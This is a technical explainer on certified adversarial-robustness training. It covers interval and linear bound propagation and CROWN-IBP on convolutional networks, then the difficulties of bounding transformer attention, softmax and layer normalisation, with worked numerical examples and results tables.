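# Certified training of transformers with interval and linear bound propagation

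## What certified training is and how it works on convolutional networks

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks whose answers come with a mathematical guarantee. For a given picture or sentence, the guarantee is that no small change within a stated range alters the network's answer. Researchers want such guarantees because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies after someone has altered them slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice.

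Researchers developed these methods on convolutional networks, image classifiers that slide small learned filters across a picture. The methods yield guarantees for a substantial share of test images, but the networks lose a good deal of ordinary accuracy. Transformers, the architecture of today's language models and many image classifiers, contain operations that convolutional networks lack, and it is far from clear that the same training works on them.

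### Surviving an attack and having a proof

For a classifier and an input whose correct label is known, the perturbation set contains every altered version of the input that the guarantee must cover. For images, it usually contains every picture in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most ε, the perturbation radius. A common choice is ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. For text, the set might contain every sentence an attacker can make by replacing words with synonyms.

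*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) gives the now standard definitions of two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy, which some papers call verified accuracy, is the share of test inputs for which the network has been proved to answer correctly on the entire perturbation set.

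A weaker test is to attack the network and see whether its prediction changes. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the network's loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. Adversarial training uses the inputs that PGD finds as training data. It often produces networks that are hard to fool, but PGD can miss inputs that would fool them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten "eight" and a small convolutional network. After 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starting points, the network still classified the worst image found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same perturbation set found an image that the network classified as a two.

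The same gap appears in the training objective. Training for robustness means minimising the worst loss over the perturbation set, and Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, place that quantity between two others that one can actually compute:

loss under attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ certified loss

Adversarial training pushes down the left-hand side, which leaves the middle free to stay high. Certified training pushes down the right-hand side, and the middle has to follow. (The newest methods for convolutional networks minimise a mixture of the two ends.)

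Computing the middle quantity exactly is NP-hard, and exact solvers can take exponentially long. They can still be used after training with a time limit. Gowal and colleagues gave their solver ten minutes per test image, tried a faster method when time ran out, and counted the image as a failure if that method was also inconclusive. Certified accuracy can therefore understate how robust a network is. Training requires a bound for every example at every step, so the bound has to be quick to compute.

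### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a useful bound with the least computation. It starts with lower and upper limits for every input value, x − ε and x + ε, and uses them to compute lower and upper limits for every activation in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output.

Most layers of a convolutional network are affine: they multiply their input by a fixed matrix of weights W and add a constant vector b. Convolutions are a special case. If the incoming limits are l and u, IBP rewrites them as a centre and a radius and treats the two separately:

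- centre: μ = (u + l)/2, which becomes Wμ + b
- radius: r = (u − l)/2, which becomes |W|r, where |W| is W with every entry made positive

The new lower and upper limits are the new centre minus and plus the new radius. The absolute value accounts for the worst case, in which every input moves in whichever direction pushes the output furthest.

The network applies an activation function between affine layers, typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval, turning [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. Bounding the whole network this way takes about as much computation as running it twice.

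IBP computes the tightest possible intervals for any single layer, but the intervals become loose when layers are chained. After each layer, IBP keeps only the range of each activation and discards the dependencies between activations, so the next layer's intervals have to cover combinations that no input can produce.

### The certified loss

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. Given lower and upper limits on all the logits, Gowal and colleagues build worst-case logits by taking the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. If the correct class still has the largest logit, the network provably classifies every input in the perturbation set correctly.

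Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, rises when the correct logit falls or any other logit rises. The certified loss is the cross-entropy evaluated on the worst-case logits, so it is at least as large as the loss on any input in the perturbation set. Because it is differentiable almost everywhere, gradient descent can reduce it, adjusting the weights until the output intervals are narrow enough for a proof.

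The correct logit and its rival depend on the same activations, but bounding them separately lets those activations take one value for the first logit and another for the second. Gowal and colleagues instead fold the subtraction of the two logits into the last affine layer and bound the difference, or margin, directly, which tightens the bound with almost no extra computation.

They then mix the certified loss with the ordinary one:

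total loss = κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2 or 0 during training. A higher final value favours clean accuracy over the guarantee. When ε is zero, the two losses are equal because the intervals have no width.

### A worked example

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, give a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU units each, and one output:

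- a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂)
- c = ReLU(4a − 2b) and d = ReLU(2a + b)
- output = d − 2c

The input is (0, 1) and the radius is 2, so x₁ lies in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3]. The first unit has centre 1 and radius (2 + 1) × 2 = 6, so it lies in [−5, 7] before ReLU and [0, 7] after it. The second unit lies in [−10, 18] before ReLU and [0, 18] after it. In the next layer, 4a − 2b lies in [−36, 28] and 2a + b in [0, 32], so c lies in [0, 28] and d in [0, 32]. The output therefore lies in [−56, 32].

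The lower limit of −56 is too low, because reaching it requires c to be 28 while d is 0. But c can be 28 only if a is 7, and d can be 0 only if a is 0. IBP does not track that c and d depend on the same a.

Linear bound propagation keeps some of that dependence. It bounds each activation below and above with linear functions instead of numbers. In its backward form, it starts at the output and substitutes these bounds layer by layer back to the input. Affine layers need no approximation. A ReLU needs one only if its input can be either negative or positive (l < 0 < u). Between l and u, the line through (l, 0) and (u, u) is then an upper bound, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a lower bound; the example uses slope 0.

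For the upper limit, c is never negative, so the output is at most d. The input of d is never negative either, so d equals 2a + b exactly. Replacing a and b by their upper lines gives

output ≤ 0.40x₁ + 3.74x₂ + 12.26

and the largest value of the right-hand side on the input box, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, is about 24.3. The gain over IBP's 32 comes mostly from x₁. It enters through a with coefficient 2.33 and through b with coefficient −1.93, and the two nearly cancel, whereas IBP adds their worst cases together. The same procedure for the lower limit gives −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875, whose smallest value is −42.

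So backward linear bounds give about [−42, 24.3], compared with IBP's [−56, 32]. The true range, which can be found by hand for a network this small, is about [−33, 18.9]. Suppose that a positive output means a correct answer. At radius 2 the network fails on some inputs, so no bound could prove it correct. At radius 0.1, plain IBP puts the output in [4.7, 7.3], which proves that the answer is correct for every input within that radius. Loose intervals matter much less when the radius is small.

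### CROWN-IBP

Linear bounds are expensive if one uses them everywhere. The lines for a ReLU depend on the limits l and u of its input, and a purely linear method computes those limits with a separate backward pass for every unit in every layer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, avoid most of that work. Their method, CROWN-IBP, takes its name from CROWN, an earlier linear bounding method, and on a plain feedforward network it has two stages:

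1. IBP runs forward through the network and supplies limits for every hidden unit.
2. A single linear pass runs backward from the margins to the input, using those limits to draw the ReLU lines. Where a coefficient is positive the pass takes the lower line, and where it is negative the upper one, so that the result is always a valid lower bound on the margin.

In the example above, the IBP limits for the hidden units give the same interval, [−42, 24.3]. The backward pass takes roughly as much computation as running the network once per class, which is practical with ten classes. Full CROWN multiplies this computation by a factor that grows with the total number of hidden units.

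CROWN-IBP trains on a weighted average of the IBP margin and the linear margin, with weight β on the linear one. Both are valid lower bounds, so their average is too. For the larger radii, Zhang and colleagues lowered β from 1 to 0 during training, which began with the tighter bound and finished with pure IBP. They had noticed that when they trained on linear bounds alone, the network's weights stayed small and its error stayed high once the radius grew, and they suspected that such training constrains a network too much. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, they kept β at 1.

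### Why the radius starts at zero

Neither method works if training begins at the full radius. Gowal and colleagues tried this with IBP at ε = 0.4 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their best model reached 11.35% accuracy, about the same as always predicting the same digit.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced much of the trouble to the random weights with which training starts. An affine layer multiplies interval widths by |W|, and at the start a ReLU halves them on average. From one layer to the next, the expected width therefore grows by a factor of

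(n/2) × average size of a weight

where n is the number of inputs to each unit. Under Xavier initialisation, a common recipe for choosing starting weights, the factor is √n/4. For the widest layer in their experiments, with 32,768 inputs, that is about 45. A few layers of this and the intervals carry no information about the network.

The remedy, called ramp-up, is to begin training with the ordinary loss and then slowly increase the radius from zero to its full value, so that the weights can adapt while the intervals are still narrow. For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps, with no perturbation for the first 5,000 and a ramp over the next 50,000. Xu and colleagues took 900 epochs (passes through the training data) to reach the full radius and trained for 2,000 in all.

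Shi and colleagues shortened the full schedule to 160 epochs. They chose starting weights that make the growth factor exactly 1, penalised wide intervals during ramp-up, and added batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales activations, after every affine layer. Batch normalisation dealt with a second problem. A ReLU whose input is always negative outputs zero with no uncertainty, so IBP training tends to switch units off, and a network with too many of these units classifies badly. Batch normalisation is easy to bound because its mean and scale are computed from unperturbed data and then treated as constants, which makes the layer an affine map.

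### Early results on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, became the main test. The first three rows at each radius come from Gowal and colleagues, and the CROWN-IBP rows come from Zhang and colleagues, with their error rates converted to accuracies.

| Radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Ordinary | 83.3% | 12.8% | none proved |
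| 2/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 84.5% | 58.0% | none proved |
| 2/255 | IBP | 70.2% | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.5% | 59.7% | 54.0% |
| 8/255 | Ordinary | 83.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 79.7% | 24.1% | none proved |
| 8/255 | IBP | 49.5% | 34.8% | 32.0% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.0% | 34.6% | 33.1% |

A network can withstand attacks and still be hard to certify. At 2/255, the adversarially trained networks withstood PGD on 58% of test images, but the exact solver could not certify a useful share of those images in the time allowed. For the certified networks, accuracy under PGD and certified accuracy are within a few percentage points of each other.

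IBP and CROWN-IBP should be compared with care because the IBP figures rest on the slow exact solver, while Zhang and colleagues certified with their own faster bounds. Gowal's team also told them that IBP's 32.0% had required an additional adversarial loss, without which the exact solver certified only 27.1%. CROWN-IBP's advantage at 8/255 is thus larger than it appears in the table. The balance between clean and certified accuracy also depends partly on the chosen final κ. With a value of 1/2, CROWN-IBP at 8/255 reached 54.5% clean and 30.5% certified accuracy.

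IBP worked surprisingly well for such a crude bound. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the network adapting to the bound during training, and their measurements support that explanation. At 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.6% of test images on the trained network, almost as many as the exact solver. The adaptation seems to be specific to the bound, though. When Zhang and colleagues certified a small IBP-trained network at the same radius with CROWN instead, certified accuracy fell from 26.7% to 17.3%. CROWN is normally tighter, but it can do worse because it sometimes bounds a ReLU from below with a line of slope 1, which can go below zero, while IBP's lower bound on a ReLU is never negative.

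Certified training was already hard to scale. IBP reached 16.0% clean and 6.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and a radius of only 1/255. Later methods have improved results mainly at small radii. Kaulen and colleagues found that well-tuned IBP and CROWN-IBP are still competitive at 8/255 in 2026.

### The parts of a transformer block

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments in a text and small square patches in an image. An embedding then turns each token into a vector. For text, the network looks the vector up in a learned table, and for an image, it applies an affine map to the patch's pixels. The network usually adds a second vector to this one to mark the token's position.

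The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with the same parts:

- **Queries, keys and values.** The block multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v.
- **Attention scores.** For every pair of tokens i and j, the block takes the dot product of the query of i and the key of j and divides it by √m, where m is the length of the key vector.
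- **Softmax.** For each token i, the block exponentiates its scores and divides each result by their sum. The outcome is a set of attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.
- **Weighted sum.** The new vector for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its attention weight. Blocks usually do this several times in parallel, in separate "heads", and combine the results with another matrix.
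- **Residual connection.** The block adds its input back to the result.
- **Layer normalisation.** For each token, the block subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.
- **Feedforward layers.** Two affine layers with an activation function between them act on each token separately, with a residual connection and layer normalisation of their own.

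Transformers share many operations with convolutional networks. Affine maps produce the queries, keys and values, and the feedforward layers are also affine apart from their activation function. Residual connections are common in convolutional networks too, and IBP handles them by adding the limits of the two branches. Convolutional networks lack the product of queries and keys, the attention softmax, the product of attention weights and values, and layer normalisation.

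Xu and colleagues sort the operations in a network into affine maps, nonlinear functions of one variable, and nonlinear functions of two variables, such as multiplication and division. A plain convolutional ReLU network needs only the first two, because each of its multiplications pairs an uncertain activation with a fixed weight. Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and all four change with the input. Softmax and layer normalisation also divide by quantities that change with the input. Unlike batch normalisation, layer normalisation computes its mean and standard deviation from the perturbed vector itself. The centre-and-radius rule does not cover these operations because it uses the absolute value of a fixed matrix W, and none of them has such a matrix.

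## Interval bounds through softmax, products and layer normalisation

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) derived interval rules for most of the missing operations: multiplication, dot products and softmax. They wanted guarantees for text classifiers and trained an attention network simpler than a transformer, but the rules apply to any network built from these operations. Given a separate interval for each input, each rule finds the tightest possible interval for a single output, but chaining several rules in attention makes the bounds very loose.

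### The box around a word's substitutes

The perturbation set for an image is already a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, whereas for a text it is a collection of separate sentences. Jia and colleagues let an attacker replace every word at once, choosing from up to eight words of similar meaning for each. The median film review in their data had 10³¹ possible variants, too many to check one by one.

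They turned this collection into a box using word vectors. For each word in the text, they took the smallest and largest value of every coordinate among the word's own vector and the vectors of its substitutes. These boxes, one per word, cover every combination of substitutions. For ramp-up, they shrank each box towards the original word's vector by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 during training and acts as the perturbation radius.

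A box also contains points that belong to no word. Suppose a word has the vector (0, 0) and its only substitute has (1, 1). The box also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the interval for x₁ − x₂ is [−1, 1], although both words give 0. Computing x₁ − x₂ for each word before taking the minimum and maximum shrinks the interval to the single point 0.

Jia and colleagues used this by passing fixed, pretrained word vectors through a small learned layer, one word at a time, and drawing the boxes around its outputs. Training could then move substitutes to where a box fits them tightly. When they drew the boxes around the pretrained vectors instead, a convolutional text classifier never got above 52.2% certified accuracy on a two-class task, compared with 72.5% for the full method. Certified training made the boxes narrower than the pretrained ones for 78.2% of the words that had substitutes, compared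 with 54.5% under ordinary training.

Giving all words of similar meaning the same vector would remove the boxes, but it would also merge words with different meanings, because chains of similar words connect them. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would have to share one vector, among them "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Adding the position vector shifts each box without changing its size. The query, key and value maps are affine, so the centre-and-radius rule gives their bounds. The first operation that rule does not cover is the product of a query and a key.

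### Products and dot products

When one of two numbers is fixed, their product is proportional to the other, so the smallest and largest products over two intervals occur when both numbers are at endpoints. Interval arithmetic therefore multiplies the endpoints in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. For [−1, 2] and [3, 4], the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, which gives [−4, 8]. This four-corner rule is still in use, for example in *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026), as a fallback when tighter bounds on the scores are not available.

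A dot product is a sum of such products, so its lower and upper limits are the sums of their lower and upper limits, respectively. Dividing the dot product by √m gives an attention score.

The rule is exact if the two numbers can vary independently, but its interval can be much too wide if they are linked. For example, the square of a number in [−1, 2] lies in [0, 4], but the four-corner rule gives [−2, 4] because it allows the number to be −1 and 2 at the same time. Queries and keys are linked in a similar way, since the block computes both from the same token vectors.

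### Softmax

An attention weight is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the other scores are as low as possible. With limits l and u for the scores, this gives

highest weight of token c = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + sum of exp(l_j) over the other tokens j)

A token's weight is lowest when its own score is at its lower bound l_c and the other scores are at their upper bounds u_j. To avoid overflow, Jia and colleagues bound the logarithm of the weight and exponentiate at the end.

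The formula uses the same value of exp(u_c) in the numerator and the denominator. This gives a tighter bound than bounding the two separately, and it guarantees that no weight's upper bound exceeds 1. But the formula bounds each weight independently. The softmax inputs that maximise token 1's weight are incompatible with those that maximise token 2's, yet the next layer receives both upper bounds as if they could occur together.

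The last step multiplies each weight by its value with the four-corner rule and adds up the results.

### An example with 32 tokens

Suppose an attention head has 32 tokens, with query and key vectors of 64 entries. Every query and key entry lies in [0.9, 1.1], and every value is exactly 1. The attention weights add up to one, so the true output is 1 for any queries and keys.

IBP proceeds as follows:

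1. Each product of a query entry and a key entry lies between 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.
2. The sum of 64 such products lies in [51.84, 77.44]. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives scores in [6.48, 9.68], around a centre of 8.
3. The highest possible weight is exp(9.68) / (exp(9.68) + 31 × exp(6.48)), or about 0.44. The lowest is about 0.0013. At the centre, every weight is 1/32, or about 0.031.
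4. The output is the sum of 32 weights, each multiplied by 1, so it lies in about [0.04, 14.1].

The 10% relative uncertainty in the queries and keys gives an upper bound on the output that is 14 times the true value. The looseness of the bound depends strongly on the size of the perturbation. With entries in [0.99, 1.01], IBP bounds the output within [0.73, 1.36]. With entries in [0.8, 1.2], the upper bound rises to 30.4, close to the limit of 32 that IBP would give if every token could have a weight of 1. Longer vectors also loosen the bounds, because the width of the score interval grows with √m.

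The interval bounds lose information in two separate ways. The first makes the bounds on the weights too loose. A score of 9.68 requires every entry of the query to be 1.1, and a score of 6.48 requires every entry to be 0.9. All 32 scores in a row use the same query, so one cannot be 9.68 while another is 6.48. If the bound kept track of the shared query, two scores could differ by at most 1.76 instead of 3.2, and each weight would lie between 0.0055 and 0.16.

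Dependence between queries and keys can narrow the range further. In the extreme case where each key entry always falls by as much as the matching query entry rises, the product of the two entries stays between 0.99 and 1, and the scores stay between 7.92 and 8.

The second loss is that the bounds on the network's next step ignore the constraint that the weights add up to one, which makes an output of 14.1 seem possible. Tracking the shared query would not be enough, since 32 weights of up to 0.16 could still add up to about 5. Using the constraint fixes the output at exactly 1, however uncertain the scores are.

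Both losses matter when the values differ from token to token. The table compares the case above with one in which half of the values are 1 and half are −1.

| What the bound uses | Output if all values are 1 | Output if half are 1 and half are −1 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate interval for each weight (IBP) | 0.04 to 14.1 | −7.05 to 7.05 |
| Only the fact that the weights add up to one | exactly 1 | −1 to 1 |
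| The score intervals and the exact softmax | exactly 1 | −0.92 to 0.92 |
| The shared query as well | exactly 1 | −0.71 to 0.71 |

### Putting the lost information back

The second row of the table holds because an average with non-negative weights always lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, state this as a bound on the output of attention, which takes almost no computation. They also give an example with three tokens whose weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The first token always receives the most attention, but the intervals alone don't show this, since they allow the first and second weights to both be 0.5. The weights must sum to 1, and the first and third take up at least 0.7 between them, so the second can have at most 0.3.

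Comparing two softmax weights means subtracting one from the other. According to *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026), interval arithmetic does this subtraction without accounting for the fact that one weight must fall when another rises. *STR-Cert* (2024), which certifies models that read text in images, reports that earlier linear bounds on softmax also ignored the constraint that the weights sum to one. Its method drops the bounds on one weight so that this constraint can hold exactly.

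The third row comes from *Vertex-Softmax*. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that a weighted sum over softmax outputs reaches its extremes when every score is at its upper or lower limit. To find the maximum, they sort the tokens by value, set the scores of the highest-value tokens to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits, and try every cut-off between the two groups. With 32 tokens, this leaves 33 candidates instead of 2³². They also prove that no valid method that uses only the values and the score intervals can give a tighter bound. Any further gain, such as the one in the table's last row, has to come from relationships between scores that the intervals omit.

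The exact softmax bound can greatly increase the share of images certified for a trained network. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested small attention networks on images of handwritten zeros and ones, cut into 16 patches, with a radius of 0.03. Of the correctly classified images, CROWN certified 20.3%, and CROWN combined with the exact softmax bound certified 77.8%. With all ten digits and a radius of 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. They used the bound to check networks after training, and the networks had a single attention block and no layer normalisation.

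*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* shows how much precision plain intervals lose inside a whole model. Zhang and colleagues perturbed the word vectors of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and tested whether the token with the most attention stayed the same. In the second layer, an attack changed that token in only 5% of cases, but IBP could prove that it stayed the same in just 3.8%.

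### Why layer normalisation is dangerous

Layer normalisation computes, for each entry i of a token's vector,

output_i = γ_i × (x_i − mean) / √(variance + c) + β_i

where γ_i and β_i are learned and c is a small stabilising constant. The original definition had no such constant, but *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) notes that all the implementations known to its authors add one for numerical stability. A common choice is c = 10⁻⁵.

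Subtracting the mean is an affine operation, so IBP can handle it with the centre-and-radius rule. The subtraction nearly doubles the width of the intervals, because in the worst case one entry rises while all the others fall. The variance is the average of the squares of these centred entries. If the interval of a centred entry contains zero, the lower bound on its square is zero. If every centred entry's interval contains zero, the lower bound on the variance is zero too.

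When the lower limit of the variance is zero, only the added constant 10⁻⁵ prevents division by zero. The lower limit of the denominator is then √10⁻⁵, or about 0.0032, so layer normalisation can multiply the upper limit of a centred entry by about 316. Softmax also involves a division, but its denominator is a sum of exponentials, whose lower limit under IBP is always positive.

The output bound grows sharply as the amount each centred entry can move approaches its distance from zero. Suppose a vector has 64 entries, half of them 1 and half −1, so that the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Set the learned scale γ_i to 1 and the shift β_i to 0. If every centred entry can move by 0.5, its distance from zero lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the standard deviation is at least 0.5 and the output bound is 1.5/0.5 = 3. If the entries can move by 0.9, the bound is 1.9/0.1 = 19. If they can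 move by 1, the lower bound on the variance is zero and the output bound is 2 × 316 = 632.

No input can produce such an output. An entry can be 2 away from the mean only if the variance is well above zero, but IBP combines the largest numerator with the smallest denominator as though they were unrelated. Zhang and colleagues show that a normalised entry, before the learned scale and shift, cannot exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value, where d is the length of the vector. This limit is about 7.9 for 64 entries. They use it to cap their bounds, and the same cap is valid for IBP. But once the cap applies, the bound no longer depends on the earlier layers, so it provides no gradient for making them more robust.

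### Dropping the variance

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, chose to change the network instead. They ran into the same problem with linear bounds, because the linear lower bound on a square is also exactly zero when the entry's interval contains zero. So they removed the division and kept the rest:

output_i = γ_i × (x_i − mean) + β_i

This is an affine map, and intervals pass through it without any of the trouble above.

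To measure the downside of the change, they trained small transformers to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews and of film-review sentences from the SST dataset. They then used their linear bounds to compute a certified radius, which is the largest change to one word's vector, in every coordinate at once, for which they could prove that the prediction stays the same. The distances between word vectors differ from network to network, so the table gives this radius as a share of the distance to the nearest word that does change the prediction.

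| Data and number of layers | Layer normalisation | Clean accuracy | Certified radius as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | Standard | 91.7% | 0.17% |
| | Without the variance | 91.5% | 27% |
| | None | 91.4% | 32% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | Standard | 92.0% | 0.013% |
| | Without the variance | 91.5% | 8% |
| | None | 91.5% | 9% |
| SST, 2 layers | Standard | 82.5% | 0.019% |
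| | Without the variance | 83.5% | 23% |
| | None | 83.5% | 23% |

Removing the variance improved the guarantee by a factor of more than 100 in every case, and clean accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. But networks with no layer normalisation did about as well, so these tasks hardly needed it. Layer normalisation is used mainly to stabilise the training of deep networks, and results from networks with one or two layers cannot show whether a deep transformer would manage without the division. The change also rules out using an existing pretrained model as it is, because its weights were trained with the division.

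Batch normalisation is a milder substitute. It still rescales the activations, but IBP can treat it as an affine map, as in convolutional networks. The developers of the verification program α,β-CROWN made this replacement in two vision transformers that they submitted to a 2023 competition for such programs (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*). The two networks reached 59.8% and 62.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the developers had also cut them down to two and three layers to make them easier to verify, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the replacement on accuracy.

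Even with the variance removed from layer normalisation, attention alone makes interval bounds too loose to be useful as layers accumulate. Shi and colleagues also used plain IBP, with their modified layer normalisation, to compute certified radii for changes to a single word in each of ten Yelp reviews.

| Layers | Certified by IBP | Certified by linear bounds | Distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction |
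|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.043 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.013 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.006 | 0.187 |

Adding a second layer cut the radius that IBP could certify by a factor of about 1,400, and adding a third cut it by a further factor of about 300, even though the deeper networks were no easier to fool. All three networks had only ordinary training, which does not optimise for narrow intervals.

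## Why a loss built on interval bounds is hard to minimise through attention

Certified training may still work for a network whose bounds are loose after ordinary training, because convolutional networks adapt to the bound once it is part of their loss. This adaptation requires a usable gradient, meaning that small changes to the weights must noticeably narrow the output intervals. Differentiating the interval rules shows that, in attention, the gradient reaching the queries and keys fades as their bounds get looser, while the gradient reaching the values grows. Most experiments on stabilising certified training use convolutional and recurrent networks, and the closest measurements on transformers come from ordinary training.

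### The softmax bound flattens out

Write the upper limit of an attention weight, given earlier, as u = exp(U) / (exp(U) + S), where U is the upper limit of the token's own score and S collects the exponentials of the other tokens' lower limits. Its derivative with respect to U is

∂u/∂U = u(1 − u)

The derivatives of the attention weight's upper limit, u, with respect to the other tokens' lower score limits add up to −u(1 − u), so no score gets a gradient larger in magnitude than u(1 − u). The derivative of the weight's lower limit, ℓ, has the same form, ℓ(1 − ℓ).

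Suppose that the scores of all n tokens have the same centre and the same width w. Then u = 1/(1 + (n − 1)exp(−w)), which gives these gradients:

| Score width w | Two tokens, either limit | 32 tokens, upper limit | 32 tokens, lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.143 | 0.00022 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0014 | 0.0000015 |

With two tokens, the gradient falls by a factor of more than 4,000 between widths of 1 and 10. With 32 tokens, the gradient of the upper limit u first rises, because u starts near 1/32 and u(1 − u) peaks at u = 1/2. This peak occurs at a width of ln 31, or about 3.4. Beyond that, each unit of width divides the gradient by nearly e. The gradient of the lower limit falls from the start.

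The gradient of the softmax bound can be tiny whether the bound is tight or loose. If one of two tokens has a score centred 10 above the other's and both scores have width 1, the leading token's weight is at least about 0.9999, so the bound is already tight. If the two scores have equal centres and width 10, either token's weight can be anywhere between 0.00005 and 0.99995, yet the queries and keys get almost no gradient to tighten the bound.

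The optimiser can make up for some of this. Adam, which Jia and colleagues used for all their models, divides each weight's average gradient by its recent typical size, so a small but consistent gradient can still move a weight at normal speed. This helps less when the training loss also includes the ordinary loss, as it usually does, because Adam then rescales the sum of the two gradients that reach the queries and keys. Once the score intervals are wide, the ordinary loss alone determines how the queries and keys change, and it does not favour narrow intervals.

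### Products keep growing

The interval bound on a product can be arbitrarily wide. If two positive numbers lie within r of a and within s of b, respectively, their product has an interval of width 2(as + br). Doubling a, b, r and s makes that interval four times as wide.

In the earlier example with 32 tokens, where every query and key entry lay in [0.9, 1.1], the scores had width 3.2. If all these entries double, their relative uncertainty is still 10%, but the score width rises to 12.8 and the softmax gradient falls from 0.25 to 0.00009. The query-key products pass on twice as much gradient, which offsets very little of this drop.

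By contrast, the certified loss can give the values very large gradients. When a token's value is positive, raising its upper bound raises the upper bound of the attention output by that amount times the token's largest possible weight. True attention weights add up to 1, but their upper bounds add up to about 14 in the example and approach a total of 32 when the score intervals are very wide. The gradients reaching the values can therefore be up to 32 times as large as they would be with real attention weights. Each block can also output intervals that are wider by a similar factor, which the next block takes as input.

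Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, also traces the difficulty to the query-key product, but with a different argument. Sorting the tokens gives the exact worst case when the values are fixed and the score intervals are given, as described earlier. But when a query and a key both vary within boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always approximate it to within 1/200 of the output's range when the score can vary by between 1.12 and 2. These results concern the hardest cases for a single head, and training may steer a network towards easier ones. Still, they mean that no efficiently computable bound can be tight on every attention head that might arise during training.

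The same work gives a reason to expect less difficulty at small radii. If no score interval is wider than Δ, the widths of all the weight intervals add up to at most 2 sinh Δ, however many tokens there are. For Δ = 0.1, that is about 0.2. At such widths the softmax is far from flat, at least when no single token dominates.

### What the optimiser can do instead

Training can lower the certified loss without the model learning anything useful about where to attend. The simplest way is to shrink the values, which shrinks the attention output and its bound in proportion. Another is to shrink the queries and keys until all scores are nearly equal, so that each of the n tokens gets a weight of about 1/n. Training can also shrink the whole attention output, so that the model relies on the residual connection, which carries each token past the attention layer without widening its interval.

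Which of these lowers the bound fastest depends on how wide the score intervals are. The table below uses the 32-token example again, with half the values equal to 1 and half to −1, so the true output always lies between −1 and 1.

| Uncertainty in queries and keys | Score width | IBP bound on the output | Queries and keys 10% smaller | Values 10% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 | ±7.05 | ±4.78 | ±6.34 |
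| 20% | 6.4 | ±15.2 | ±13.6 | ±13.7 |
| 30% | 9.6 | ±15.97 | ±15.79 | ±14.37 |
| 40% | 12.8 | ±16.00 | ±15.98 | ±14.40 |

At 10% uncertainty, shrinking the queries and keys works much better than shrinking the values. At 30%, changing the queries and keys has little effect, while shrinking the values still gives the full 10%. Certified training should therefore tend to weaken the attention output of a network that starts with wide score bounds, and to flatten the attention of one that starts with narrow score bounds.

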